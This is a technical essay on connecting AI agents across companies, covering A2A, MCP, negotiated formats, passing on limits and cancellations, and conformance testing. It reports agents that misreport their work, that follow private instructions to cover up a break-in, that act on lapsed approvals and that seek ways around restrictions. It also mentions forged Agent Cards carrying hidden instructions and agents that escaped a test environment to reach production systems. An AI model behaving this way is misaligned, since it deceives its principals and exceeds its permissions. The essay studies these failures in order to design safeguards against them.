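| Conduct (6) | Claims to have done something it did not do; reveals private information; follows a private instruction despite contrary evidence; colludes with competitors; looks for a way around its restrictions; acts on an approval outside its valid period |

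Several of these failures happened because the two sides understood a message differently. In one legal scenario, the lead agent wrote that it had not reviewed an expert's report because the report was "not provided". Another agent on the team had the report, but the lead had not contacted any of the other three agents. A lawyer would take "not provided" to mean that the client's files didn't include the report, when it meant only that the lead agent had not asked for it.

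For anyone connecting agents, the most important finding by Shekkizhar and colleagues is that in no run did an agent fetch a document again, or go back to a source, to test another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes repeat a calculation. In some scenarios a re-check was impossible because only the other agent could open the source. But in one web-search task every agent had internet access, and the coordinator still accepted quotations from the other agents and filed the answer with the remark "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions". The quotations were genuine, but the coordinator had not opened any of the four sources.

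A team can fail because its agents accept a false claim from one of them. In another version of the task, only one agent had web access. Its usual browsing tool rejected two requests, so it told the other agents that it could not look anything up, and the team failed. A different model in the same position tried an ordinary shell command and found the answer within the same restrictions.

Even when agents noticed a contradiction, they often did nothing useful about it. In a simulated break-in, an analyst agent's evidence showed that the attacker had used a server called vpn-gw-2. The lead agent, which had private instructions to cover this up, isolated vpn-gw-1. The analyst asked which server the lead had isolated, objected to the answer and described the conflict in its report, but still entered vpn-gw-1 in the field for the isolated server. Software that processed only that field would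 have treated the wrong server as the source of the attack. In a contract negotiation, a seller's agent estimated that a package of extra terms was worth between $6,550 and $10,350 to the customer and raised the price by $8,450. It never subtracted one figure from the other, which would have shown that the customer would lose $1,900 if the terms were worth only the low estimate.

Checks worked when the process required them. In one scenario, an agent had to compare a trained model's output with a reference before releasing the model. The first version failed by a wide margin, and the agent approved the release only after later versions matched exactly. The researchers conclude that a system without such built-in checks is only as reliable as its least reliable agent.

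When Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced A2A's bindings with a direct relay, results did not shift in any consistent direction. They varied more with message length and the number of agents than with the transport, so better delivery would not have fixed most of these failures. Delivery may still matter in practice, because every message in the study passed through a hub that the researchers controlled, whereas companies have to cope with each other's gateways, restarts and queues.

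The study has other limits, most of them stated in the paper. Analysis agents did much of the sorting, and people checked as many of the results as they could, so the list may be incomplete. This matters most for the finding that no agent ever re-checked a claim, since a single overlooked example would disprove it. Each model ran only in a harness that suited it, so the model's effect can't be separated from the harness's. The scenarios were also built to expose failures, and some gave agents instructions to deceive. The results show which failures can occur with recent models, but not how often a company should expect them.

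### Can agents negotiate their own formats?

Some researchers instead suggest that people may not need to agree on schemas in advance if two language models can discuss what a field means. The best-developed version of this idea is Agora, a protocol for negotiating other protocols. Its designers include Wooldridge, who had criticised the older agent languages.

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) starts from a trade-off between letting agents discuss anything, keeping each exchange cheap, and leaving developers little to build. A fixed banking format is cheap to run and easy to adopt but covers only banking. Natural language covers everything, but running a model on every message is expensive. Formal ontologies can describe almost any subject, but developers must program each agent to use them.

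Agora lets agents switch between communication methods depending on how common an exchange is. They use an existing standard and human-written software for very common exchanges, and natural language for rare ones. For exchanges in between, they agree on a protocol document, a plain-text description of the messages and what they mean. Each document's identifier is a hash, a short code calculated from its text, so any change to the text produces a new identifier.

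Suppose a buyer's agent sends an order with the hash of a protocol document. If the supplier's agent has no program that handles that document, its language model reads the document and answers the order directly. When similar orders keep arriving, the model writes a program to process them, so later orders no longer need the model. If the program fails, the two agents return to natural language. They can also share the document with agents that have never dealt with either of them.

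In a demonstration with 100 agents, Marro and colleagues found that Agora cost about a fifth as much as conducting every exchange in natural language. The agents also developed working protocols for a complex task without human help. This is good evidence that models can create formats and that reusing them saves money. Agents need to be able to create formats because no committee will ever write a standard for every request one company might make of another.

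The saving does not show that the agents understood each other. A hash proves that both sides have the same text, but people often interpret the same text differently, as the developers of A2A's libraries have. Suppose a protocol document defines a field as "the maximum price in euros". The buyer's model writes a program that includes tax in the maximum, and the supplier's model writes one that excludes it. Both programs accept every order, so neither fails and the agents never return to natural language to discuss it. The programs will repeat the disagreement on every order, whereas a model that interpreted each order afresh might have asked about tax on some of them.

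Marro and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They describe natural language as inherently ambiguous and give the example of an agent that asks for a temperature in Fahrenheit from a tool that replies in Celsius. They propose moving frequent exchanges into structured formats, and prefer human-written standards for the most frequent ones. Agora therefore supports fixed schemas wherever many companies often do the same thing, as in most purchasing and most medicine.

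The survey *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) judged proposals like Agora, which let agents invent formats, to be at a very early stage and warned that companies might not widely accept them. Among the protocols that Sander and colleagues classified in June 2026, only Agora and ANP let agents create formats while they are running.

Zhou and Peng (2026) propose the opposite approach in *Structured Data Schema Interaction*, a draft that is not an official standard. The receiving agent publishes its fields in advance with a description of what each means, and the sender's model translates the user's request into those fields. They argue that this limits the drift in meaning when models interpret free text at both ends. Only the sender's model now has to interpret free text, but it can still make mistakes, such as putting a price before tax in a field meant for the total.

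A company can use both approaches, choosing between them according to what is at stake. Agents can negotiate a format for comparing chair colours, where a mistake wastes a few minutes. Before they use a negotiated format for an order, a payment or a prescription, a person on each side should read the protocol document and run the same examples through both agents' programs. One example should have a price that is just above the limit with tax and just below it without.

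### A procedure for checking meaning

The checks below suit any exchange that leads to a binding action. Ordinary code should make the comparisons, because the agents in the recorded runs often had the facts they needed but did not act on them.

1. Use shared code lists. Send each code with the name and edition of its list and a plain description, such as "CH-12, supplier's 2026 catalogue, black office chair". The receiver looks up the code and stops if the description does not match. This works only if the sender takes the code and the description from separate places. If its software generates the description from a wrong code, the two will always agree. The receiver should also look for patterns that make no sense, such as one code on two products with different names, which was the sign of the VA error.

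2. State the unit and scope of every number. A quantity needs a unit, such as chairs or boxes. A price needs a currency and a list of what it covers, and a deadline needs a time zone. The buyer's limit of 2,000 euros would have held if the order had stated that it included tax and delivery. Write down events as well as values. If the supplier can discontinue a chair after accepting an order, the agreement must define the message that reports this. VA's interface had no such definition for a medicine that a doctor had stopped.

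3. Read the order back before acting on it. The receiver sends a summary of what it is about to do, and the buyer's software compares it with the office manager's original request:

```json
{
  "orderNumber": "PO-0417",
  "item": {
    "list": "supplier-catalogue-2026",
    "code": "CH-12",
    "name": "Office chair, black"
  },
  "quantity": { "value": 10, "unit": "chair" },
  "total": {
    "amount": "1900.00",
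    "currency": "EUR",
    "includes": ["tax", "delivery"]
  },
  "deliverBy": "2026-12-11T17:00:00+00:00",
  "doneWhen": "delivered"
}
```

The supplier must build this summary from the booking it has prepared. A copy of the buyer's message would prove only that the message arrived. If VA's repository had echoed back the wrong number, the echo would have matched the message it received. The buyer should compare the summary with the manager's request, because its own agent may have garbled the order before sending it. In A2A, the sales agent can pause the task for input, send the summary and wait for approval.

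In one negotiation that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, a buyer's agent listed the contract's length, monthly commitment and discount before filing, so that the two records would agree "line by line". The records matched and the run received full marks, but one success is weak evidence. A read-back like this can also confirm only that both sides have the same terms, not that the terms are good. In 73 of 175 valid agreements in the contract scenarios, the two sides filed matching contracts although other terms would have made them better off overall. Read-backs also take time, so a minor message, such as a request for a brochure, doesn't need one.

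4. Check important claims at their source. Decide in advance which claims could change the decision, such as "in stock" or "approved by finance", and have software look them up in the system that holds the record. If the buyer cannot open the supplier's stock system, it can ask for a document that it can verify, such as a reservation number that the warehouse will confirm. A reference to the source, like the provenance that Eon attaches to its answers, tells the buyer where to look but does not replace looking. Two agents that agree may both have copied the same web page, so count sources and not agents. Label anything that nobody has checked as the supplier's claim. If a check finds a contradiction, the software should block the order until a person or a fixed rule resolves it. Recording the conflict in a comment is not enough, as the analyst's report on the break-in showed.

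5. Define "done" by evidence that both companies can inspect. This applies Singh's idea of public commitments. For the chairs, the two companies might agree on these meanings:

| Status | What must be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Booked | The supplier has reserved ten chairs at a total within the limit | An approved read-back and an order number |
| Dispatched | The haulier has all ten chairs | A tracking number that the haulier's own system recognises |
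| Delivered | Ten undamaged chairs have reached the right office | A delivery note signed by someone who counted them |

The companies must also decide which status ends the A2A task. A client cannot subscribe to further updates once a task is completed, so if the task ends at "booked", the buyer needs a second task to follow the delivery. If a task is marked "completed" without the agreed evidence, the buyer's software should treat it as unfinished and leave it on the list of overdue work. Someone outside both development teams should then read the definitions and explain what each status means. If that person thinks "delivered" includes assembling the chairs, the definition should state that it doesn't.

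## Carry permissions, limits and cancellations from agent to agent

Two agents can agree on what every word of an order means and still lose the conditions attached to it, such as a permission that someone must grant first, a limit on the work, or a cancellation. These conditions are easy to lose in a handoff because the next agent can do its work without them. An order for chairs that goes missing soon appears on the buyer's list of overdue work, but if only a condition is lost, the chairs arrive, both companies' records match and nobody looks for a fault. Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded agents changing limits when they delegated work and acting on approvals that had lapsed.

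### One program's mistake exposed private posts on other servers

Pixelfed is photo-sharing software that, like Mastodon, uses the ActivityPub standard. A Mastodon user can lock an account so that only approved followers see its private posts. When someone on another server asks to follow the account, that person's server sends a Follow request. The user's server answers with an Accept or a Reject, or never answers. Under ActivityPub, the follower's server should record the follow only after it receives an Accept.

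*Pixelfed leaks private posts from other Fediverse instances* (fokus, 2025) is the discoverer's first-hand account of the leak. In March 2025, the author's partner noticed that a stranger had liked one of her followers-only posts. The author opened an account on pixelfed.social, pressed "follow" on the partner's locked account, and could immediately read all her private posts.

Two faults in Pixelfed combined to cause this. A locked account has a property called `manuallyApprovesFollowers`. Pixelfed published this property for its own users but did not read it for users on other servers, so it treated every outside account as unlocked. It also recorded follows of unlocked accounts without waiting for the Accept. Pixelfed still sent the Follow request, so the partner's server received an ordinary request awaiting approval, but rejecting it had no effect on Pixelfed.

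Mastodon let a server fetch a user's private posts only if the user had approved at least one follower there, but that server then decided which of its own users could read them. One approved follower on pixelfed.social therefore exposed a person's private posts to anyone who opened an account there. MITRE's *CVE-2025-30741* (2025), the official record of the flaw, confirms that it affected people on other servers who had any follower on Pixelfed. They could not detect the exposure, and removing their Pixelfed followers would have protected only later posts.

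If Pixelfed had waited for the Accept, the unread property would have caused at most a missing padlock icon. Instead, the software treated missing information about a restriction as proof that no restriction existed. A sales agent makes the same mistake if it receives an order without a price ceiling and concludes that the buyer has no limit.

The repair also went badly. In a private report, fokus asked Pixelfed's only maintainer to hold back the fixes until administrators could prepare. The maintainer replied after about 30 hours and two days later published the fixes in the public code repository, where anyone could use them to work out the flaw. A request for a small release with only the security fixes failed. Version 0.12.5 contained more than 450 changes and needed a newer version of PHP, which forced some administrators to upgrade their whole operating system. The release notes from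 Pixelfed (2025) list "add Reject Follow support" among dozens of routine updates and do not mention a vulnerability. Fediverse Report, a newsletter, found that few administrators told their users about the leak.

### Doctors could send a prescription but not a stop

Pixelfed ignored a restriction that the standard already supported. The American electronic prescribing standard supported cancellations, but for years many doctors had no working way to send one.

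When a doctor stops a medicine, the pharmacy needs to know, because the old prescription may have refills left. The national prescribing standard has included a cancellation message, CancelRx, since 2010. Supporting it was optional for both record systems and pharmacies, and the federal incentive programme did not explicitly reward it. *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions* (Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues, 2018) suggests that each side waited for the other, since the message is useless until both support it. The doctor's record showed the medicine as stopped whether or not the pharmacy had received the cancellation.

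ACP Internist's *‘Discontinued’ medications a problem when using EHRs* (2013) reports that doctors at a large group practice in Massachusetts electronically stopped 83,902 long-term medicines, such as blood thinners and diabetes pills. A pharmacy dispensed 1,218 of them (1.5 per cent) at least once in the following year. One of the researchers told HealthDay, in *Discontinued Meds May Still Get Dispensed*, that 12 per cent of the refilled medicines caused some potential harm, ranging from nausea to low blood pressure and possible allergic reactions. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* cautions that the 1.5 per cent covers only the practice's own pharmacy and that the 12 per cent comes from a review of selected high-risk medicines.

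Some doctors typed the instruction to stop a drug into the next prescription instead. Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues searched 1.4 million new prescriptions from one week in November 2016 and found 9,735 with such an instruction in a free-text field, usually the one for notes. One read "This is a dose increase. Discontinue 10 mg dose." The pharmacy's software would add the new dose and leave the old one active unless a pharmacist read the note and acted on it. The researchers did not measure how often pharmacists missed these instructions.

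UW Health, a Wisconsin hospital and clinic group, switched on CancelRx in October 2017. In *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions*, Watterson, Stone and colleagues (2022) studied 49,129 prescriptions for opioids, sedatives and stimulants that were stopped in the year before and the year after. They counted a success if the pharmacy's software also showed the prescription as stopped within 72 hours. The success rate jumped by an estimated 77.7 percentage points and stayed high. This estimate comes from a fitted trend and must be somewhat too high, because the rate had already reached about 30 per cent and can't exceed 100. The improvement is still far too large for the method to explain, and two other studies the paper cites found success rates of 92.4 and 93 per cent. None of these figures measures how many patients had already collected the medicine.

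Three features of UW Health's system would suit agents too. The record system sends the cancellation unless the doctor opts out. The message refers to the original prescription by its electronic identifier, so the pharmacy's software can find and block that prescription automatically. If the network can't deliver the message, it notifies clinic staff, who contact the pharmacy themselves.

Automatic matching also changed how people worked. In *CancelRx implementation*, researchers watched pharmacy staff nine months after a switch and saw 16 stopped prescriptions, 10 of which arrived by CancelRx. Pharmacists gave these messages low priority because they knew the software had already blocked any prescription it could match. A pharmacy that works this way needs a separate alarm for messages that match no prescription.

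### What a signed Agent Card proves

Before an agent passes on a restricted order, it has to identify the agent it is dealing with. In A2A it does this using the other agent's Agent Card, which the card's owner may sign. The owner's software removes the signature field and any unset default values, puts the remaining fields in a fixed order, and signs the result with a private key. The client repeats the first two steps on the card it received and uses the owner's public key to check the signature. The check fails if someone has changed the supplier's address since the card was signed.

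Ghumare describes two attacks that security researchers have identified. An attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address, or write a description containing instructions aimed at the client's model. A signature stops the copied card only if the client already knows which key belongs to the supplier. Otherwise, a forger could sign the copy with a new key and link to it, because a signed card may include a web address for fetching the public key. A signature also doesn't stop hidden instructions that the signer wrote. Signing is optional, and the A2A Protocol specification recommends but does not require that clients check signatures.

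AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes a signed "badge" that wraps the card in a credential from a named issuer. A company with no previous connection to the agent can then verify who published it, but must still decide whether to trust the issuer. The badge identifies the agent but does not show whether the office manager approved a particular order.

### Asking for permission during a task

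A2A handles such approvals with the state `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. An agent puts its task into this state when it needs a credential it lacks or a person's approval for a destructive step. The agent must normally explain what it needs. The client can grant the request, refuse it, negotiate or take it to someone else. If the client is working for another agent, it can put its own task into the same state, and the request can move up the chain until it reaches a person.

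AGNTCY quotes a working draft of the specification that forbids agents to treat entering the state as authorisation for any operation. Agents also may not assume that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages on the same task. A2A leaves the scope, duration and withdrawal of an approval to the agent's developer, the credential's issuer or an extension. For example, if a purchasing agent answers "approved" when a supplier asks to exceed a ceiling, one supplier's software might apply the approval only to that order, while another's might apply it to every order that day.

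Credentials should go directly to the agent that asked for them, over a secure channel outside the A2A conversation. If an access token is in the messages, every agent on the route can read it and perhaps use it. The earlier A2A specification of May 2025 had the client supply new credentials in a follow-up message, and MuleSoft documents a gateway policy in which the message contains an access token. If companies can't avoid sending a credential in a message, the current specification recommends encrypting it and binding it to the agent that requested it.

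When a credential is delivered separately, the agent may resume work as soon as it arrives, without waiting for another message from the client. A client that isn't following the task may then act as if the task were still paused and there were plenty of time to cancel it.

### Who is asking after two handoffs

An agent usually logs in to the next agent with its own account, so the user's identity can be lost at the first handoff. At Eon, the data company, this would produce wrong answers, because teams define terms such as "active customer" differently. Schifter reports that A2A has no standard place for the user's identity. Eon therefore writes it into the `contextId`, which groups the messages in a conversation. The specialist agent extracts the identity and reads Eon's data catalogue with that user's token, so the user's permissions still apply.

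This works because Eon controls both agents. The A2A Protocol specification advises clients not to create a `contextId` unless they understand how the server will process it. Another company's agent might treat Eon's identifier as a meaningless label and answer using a shared account's permissions. A name in an identifier also doesn't prove who sent the request, since any client that can reach the agent could write a manager's name there.

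Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, compares four ways for a gateway to pass on a user's identity. The gateway can call the next system under its own account, which hides the user. It can forward the user's token unchanged, which gives the next system a token meant for a different system. It can name the user in a header, which is weak evidence unless the receiver can verify it. Trent prefers the fourth option, exchanging the token for a new one that works only at the next system. The new token names the user as the subject and the agent as the actor, so the log records that the purchasing agent acted on the manager's request.

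Even that token may allow more than the task needs. AGNTCY's software lets an administrator list the tools an agent may use and mark some as needing approval. It checks the list on every call, so a change can take effect on the next one. This works for MCP, where each request names a tool. An A2A message has no field for the skill or operation the client wants, so policy software between two A2A agents has to rely on the free text. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the client declares the operation in advance. The declaration may only narrow the client's existing permissions, because otherwise a client could gain a permission by claiming it.

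AGNTCY supports its case with an OpenAI evaluation in which agents escaped their test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached another company's production systems. The episode shows how far an agent may go to finish a task. It is weaker evidence that task-level permissions would help, because they limit what an agent can do with its own credentials but do not fix flaws in the software around it.

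### What CancelTask guarantees

`CancelTask` asks a remote agent to stop, but the A2A specification warns that "success is not guaranteed". The client has to read the reply carefully:

| Reply | What the client knows | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The task is cancelled | The agent reports that it has stopped | It has already spent money, or another agent is still working for it |
| The task is still working | The agent has received the request | The work may finish anyway |
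| Error: the task is not cancelable | The agent will not cancel it now | The order may have gone through |
| Error: task not found | The agent has no such task that this client can see | The agent cancelled and deleted it, or the client has the wrong identifier |

The specification's description of cancellation does not require the agent to undo anything or to cancel work it has delegated. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page on cancelling tasks, says that if the agent supports cancellation, clients should expect no more updates afterward. A client therefore can't treat a lack of updates as confirmation that everything has stopped. Cancelling is idempotent, so a client can safely resend the request until it gets a definite answer.

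Before cancelling a task, the remote agent must also check that the caller has access to it, as A2A requires. According to Mindgard's *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension*, the published Tasks extension for MCP lacks a rule tying each task to its owner. Unless developers add their own check, anyone who obtains a task's identifier can read its result or cancel it.

### A 500-dollar limit, a noon expiry and a cancellation at 11:58

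Suppose the manager of a New York office needs a projector for an afternoon meeting. At 11:40 the manager approves up to 500 dollars, including tax and delivery, and the approval expires at noon. The purchasing agent sends the order to a supplier's sales agent, which reserves a projector for 430 dollars including tax. The sales agent then asks a courier's agent to deliver it, and sends these fields with the request:

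```json
{
  "orderNumber": "PO-0622",
  "approvedBy": "office-manager@example.com",
  "approvalNumber": "AP-118",
  "action": "deliver-one-projector",
  "limit": { "amount": "70.00", "currency": "USD", "includes": ["tax"] },
  "expires": "2026-12-11T17:00:00Z"
}
```

The limit is now 70 dollars because the projector has used 430. If the sales agent had copied the original 500, the total bill could have reached 930 dollars without either company exceeding the limit it received. The expiry is in universal time because a courier in Chicago might take "noon" to mean an hour later than intended. An agent may pass on an earlier expiry but never a later one.

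Each agent needs a rule for every field that fails to arrive:

| Missing field | Purchasing agent | Sales agent | Courier's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver or approval number | Asks the manager | Rejects the order | Rejects the delivery, even if the supplier has an account |
| Action | Asks the manager | Asks the purchasing agent | Asks the sales agent |
| Limit | Asks the manager, who may answer "none" | Quotes a price but reserves nothing | Quotes a price but books nothing |
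| Expiry | Asks the manager | Treats the approval as expired | Treats the approval as expired |
| Order number | Creates one | Rejects the order | Rejects the delivery |

These rules work only if the receiving software refuses restrictions it can't read, so the fields need a must-understand flag or a required profile.

At 11:58 the manager finds a projector in a cupboard and cancels. The purchasing agent can cancel only the sales agent's task, because the courier's agent created a separate task with its own identifier. The sales agent has to find the courier's task under PO-0622 and cancel it too. The sales agent should keep its own task in the working state until the courier confirms the cancellation, because "cancelled" is a final state and the manager would take it to mean nobody is coming.

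If the courier hasn't booked a van, cancelling costs nothing. If it booked one at 11:57 for 45 dollars, the cancellation is too late to prevent the booking. The sales agent should report the booking and any charge so that the manager can decide whether to send the driver away.

The cancellation may also get lost between the sales agent and the courier. The expiry still protects the manager, because the courier's software checks the time immediately before it books and refuses at 12:01. It could still have booked a van between 11:58 and noon, so the lost message leaves two minutes of risk instead of a whole afternoon. Every approval should have an expiry because it works without any further message. But if approvals are so short that a manager must renew them every few minutes, the manager may start approving without reading.

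### Text, structured fields or signed credentials

The purchasing agent could send the same restrictions as a sentence, as structured fields, or in a signed credential that each agent can narrow but not widen before passing it on.

| | Text | Structured fields | Signed, narrowing credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can ordinary code check the limit? | Unreliably | Yes | Yes |
| Can the courier detect a limit that the sales agent raised? | No | No | Yes |
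| Does a lost cancellation stop the work? | No | Only at expiry | Only at expiry |
| Can A2A agents use it now? | Yes | Yes, with a shared profile or extension | Only experimentally |

The prescription study shows how hard it is to interpret text with ordinary code. Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues first searched 200,000 prescriptions and found 4,579 possible stop orders, but 4,106 were false alarms. The abbreviation "DC", for "discontinue", also matched the drug name Adcirca. Their final search needed 41 terms and 52 exclusions. A language model would do much better, but it can also change the wording as it passes the message on, so that "no more than 500 dollars, by noon" becomes "about 500 dollars, today". Text is still the best form for the person who has to approve the request.

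Structured fields let the courier read the limit correctly. But the courier still has to trust the sales agent to pass it on honestly and accurately, because the courier can't tell whether the purchasing agent set the limit at 70 dollars or 500. That trust may be acceptable between companies that have a contract and compare their records afterwards.

A signed credential removes this dependence. AGNTCY's sample credential names the user, the chain of agents acting for that user, the task, the permitted action and an expiry time. It is tied to a cryptographic key, so another agent cannot use a copy. To pass on a smaller limit, the sales agent would ask the issuer for a narrower credential, and the issuer would refuse to issue a wider one.

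AGNTCY does not issue such credentials yet. It still has to define their format, connect its approvals to A2A's paused state, and specify how a client declares an operation. A2A's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026), which also covers authorisation during a task, is experimental and may change. AGNTCY's sample has no spending limit, and adding one to each credential would not limit the total. If the sales agent gave two couriers valid credentials for 70 dollars each, they could spend 140 dollars between them, because checking a credential's signature does not show how much has already been spent.

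Until these credentials are available, the courier's software can look up AP-118 in the buyer's own system just before it books. That system holds the original limit, deducts each amount as it approves it, and already has the manager's cancellation, so one lookup catches a raised limit, a second courier and a lost cancellation. The drawback is that the courier must refuse every booking while the buyer's system is down. Structured fields and a short expiry are enough for a box of printer paper.

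## Test conformance, then test real pairs of agents

An expiry time protects the office manager only if the courier's software checks it before booking a van. The developer may have written that check incorrectly, for example by comparing a local time with a time in UTC. Four kinds of test can find such a fault before a customer does, but no single kind catches every broken connection.

### Four kinds of test

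Schema validation checks that a single message uses only permitted fields and types. It takes little enough computation to run on every message, in live use as well as in testing. It rejects an order in which the quantity is the word "ten" instead of a number, but accepts an order for ten boxes of two chairs when the buyer wanted ten chairs.

A conformance test checks one implementation against the text of a standard. A test program plays the other party, sends prepared messages, including bad ones, and checks that each reply and the order of messages match the standard. However, the test can be no clearer than the standard. The A2A specification has conflicting rules on whether an agent must reply at once or wait until the task has finished, so a test of either rule would fail agents that follow the other.

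An interoperability test makes two particular implementations complete a task together. It would expose a buyer's agent that treats an immediate reply as a finished order, but it can miss an error that both sides share, such as leaving tax out of a limit that should include it. The result also applies only to that pair, so a supplier's agent that works with a buyer's agent written in Python may still fail with one written in Go.

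An end-to-end test checks what the final user receives, and the most useful version injects faults along the way. A tester might order chairs from the manager's screen, discard the supplier's reply, wait for the retry and then count the orders in the warehouse. Checking what the final user received could have caught VA's wrong medicine numbers. These tests are slow, and a failure rarely shows which component caused it. They also cover only the faults somebody thought to inject.

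It makes sense to run the quicker conformance tests first, since a misspelt field can waste a day of end-to-end testing. Many companies seem to skip them. For API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), a researcher probed every reachable host in a catalogue of API providers and found 65 organisations that publish an Agent Card. Only ten had a card that a conformant client could read. The mistakes included a list where the format requires an object, and cards missing from the standard address. The catalogue is not a random sample of A2A users, but skipped tests are a plausible explanation for the faulty cards, because a company that publishes one receives no error and may never learn that clients couldn't read it.

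A card can be valid even if it doesn't point to an A2A agent. API Evangelist (2026) found that several of the ten readable cards described MCP servers. The card from Pydantic, a software company, lists MCP as its preferred transport and points to an MCP address. A purchasing agent could validate that card and still have no A2A agent to send an order to.

### MCP's conformance suite and its three tiers

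Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* (2025) describes the official conformance suite for MCP. The suite tests a client by starting a test server for it to connect to, and tests a server by connecting to it as a client. It records the messages and checks them against the specification, but does not connect two real products to each other.

The project uses the results to rank its SDKs. Harper and Weinberger (2025), in *SDKs Tiering System*, proposed three tiers in SEP-1730 (a SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is MCP's formal document for a change). Developers could not tell which libraries supported which features, or how soon maintainers would fix a security bug. The current requirements, from Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, include these:

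| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required conformance tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| Support for new protocol features | Before the new version's release | Within six months | No commitment |
| Time to fix a critical bug | 7 days | Two weeks | No requirement |
| Stable release | Required | At least one | Not required |

A library can drop a tier if tests on its latest stable release fail continuously for four weeks. A Tier 1 library can drop if even one test fails for that long.

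A single score can obscure large differences between a library's server and client results. According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*, an audit in August 2026 found that the PHP library passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests. Of the 40 failures, 38 concerned OAuth, the standard by which a client obtains permission to use a server. The combined score would be 66 per cent, far from both the server score of 100 per cent and the client score of 20 per cent. A company can reasonably publish a tool with this library, but should not rely on it for an agent that has to log in to other companies' tools.

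The Ruby library's team closed such gaps quickly. In March 2026 the library was in Tier 3, with 83.3 per cent of server tests passed and no client ready for testing. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported 100 per cent for both server and client by version 1.0, which put the library in Tier 2. It later reached Tier 1 with full marks on both scored versions of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An undated record for the MCP Java SDK lists all 44 server checks and all 15 authorisation scenarios as passed, but only three of four general client scenarios.

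A score of 100 per cent still leaves much untested. It excludes tests that maintainers have marked as pending, skipped or disputed, and tests of experimental features. No tier requires protocol extensions such as Tasks, whose published rules do not tie a task to its owner. Harper and Weinberger also began with server tests, because most developers who use the libraries write servers.

The green tick on a library's code page is even weaker evidence of conformance. Maintainers can give the suite a list of known failures, and the automated build then passes unless an unlisted test fails or a listed one passes. Maintainers therefore have to keep the list up to date. This is a sensible way to catch new faults without blocking other work, but the PHP library's lists covered every client failure that the audit found, so its build could pass with four in five client tests failing.

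### No final change without a test

A conformance suite goes out of date as its protocol grows, so a library could pass every test while missing the newest features. The Model Context Protocol project's SEP-2484 addresses this by requiring a test before a protocol change becomes final. The requirement covers any change that another party could detect from the messages or from side effects such as an HTTP status code.

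The sponsor who guides the change through review must make sure that somebody writes a test scenario and that the reference implementation passes it. A separate traceability file lists each requirement and recommendation in the proposal, with either the check that covers it or the reason it has none. The file doesn't need entries for permissions ("may").

The same method suits the office-order profile. The names of the tests are invented:

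| Rule in the profile | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier must refuse an order with an unknown condition | `unknown-condition` | Error |
| The supplier must not book above the limit | `one-cent-over` | Error |
| The supplier should list the notes it ignored | `unknown-note` | Warning |
| The supplier must delete delivery addresses after a year | None, because no message reveals it | Inspect the supplier's records instead |

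The last column follows MCP's practice of reporting a broken recommendation as a warning. The Python library broke only a recommendation when it failed to send a notification about changed tools, so a test for this would not have lowered its score.

SEP-2484 also lets implementers dispute a test that they believe contradicts the specification, which takes precedence over the tests. A disputed test does not count towards a tier until the parties resolve the dispute, and the protocol's core maintainers can make the final ruling. Some disputes will turn out to be about unclear wording. Writing tests early also helps expose such wording, because a vague rule is hard to test.

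The arrangement has weaknesses. The sponsor confirms that every rule has an entry but does not review the test code, so an entry may point to a weak test. One person may write the proposal, the reference implementation and the test, and leave the same difficult case out of all three even without misreading anything. The requirement for an entry also doesn't apply to earlier changes, so many of the 275 clauses that Yang, Bai and Lu examined in the 2025 specification may never get one, although the project welcomes tests for them.

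### A2A's compatibility kit, integration kit and Inspector

A2A has separate tools for conformance and interoperability, and the Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK) is the one for conformance. A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)*, which describes the kit for version 0.3, divides the tests into five groups. Mandatory tests cover the core of the protocol. Capability tests apply only to features that the Agent Card declares, so an agent that advertises streaming must pass the streaming tests. Equivalence tests compare an agent's behaviour across the bindings it offers. Quality tests cover simultaneous requests, unusual input and recovery from errors, and feature tests cover optional extras.

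The kit then assigns one of four levels:

| Level | Mandatory | Capability | Quality | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant | Any failure | – | – | – |
| Mandatory | 100% | – | – | – |
| Recommended | 100% | At least 85% | At least 75% | – |
| Full-featured | 100% | At least 95% | At least 90% | At least 80% |

The kit describes the "recommended" level as ready for production, but an agent can reach it while failing a quarter of the quality tests. Those tests cover the problems most likely to cause a second order for chairs. Quality failures also don't stop an automated build by default. A developer can change this with one setting, and any company whose agent spends money should do so.

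The kit also requires the agent under test to recognise certain test messages. If a message identifier starts with a set phrase, the agent must keep the task running long enough for the kit to disconnect and reconnect. This makes the test practical, but the agent then contains code that live orders never use. A reviewer should check that everything else in the test ran through the same code as a real order.

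UltraSkye describes the official kit as a tool for people who write SDKs and offers a quicker one, *a2a-compliance*, for people who operate agents. The quicker tool assigns the same four levels, adds security checks and compares each result with an earlier one to show what has changed.

A standard's official conformance tool can pass an implementation that breaks the standard. API Evangelist found nine organisations that publish a catalogue under ARD, a newer standard for discovering AI services. Four of the catalogues passed ARD's conformance tool, but none fully followed the underlying data format. The sample is small and the standard was a nine-week-old draft, so this may be weak evidence about mature tools.

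A2A's Integration Test Kit (ITK) tests pairs of libraries. A test program gives the first agent an instruction with others nested inside it. The agent carries out its own part, reads the next agent's card and forwards the rest. The last agent's reply returns along the same route, and the test program checks the record of every hop. The kit calculates a single route that uses each of the *n*(*n* − 1) one-way links among *n* agents exactly once, so a test of four agents covers twelve links.

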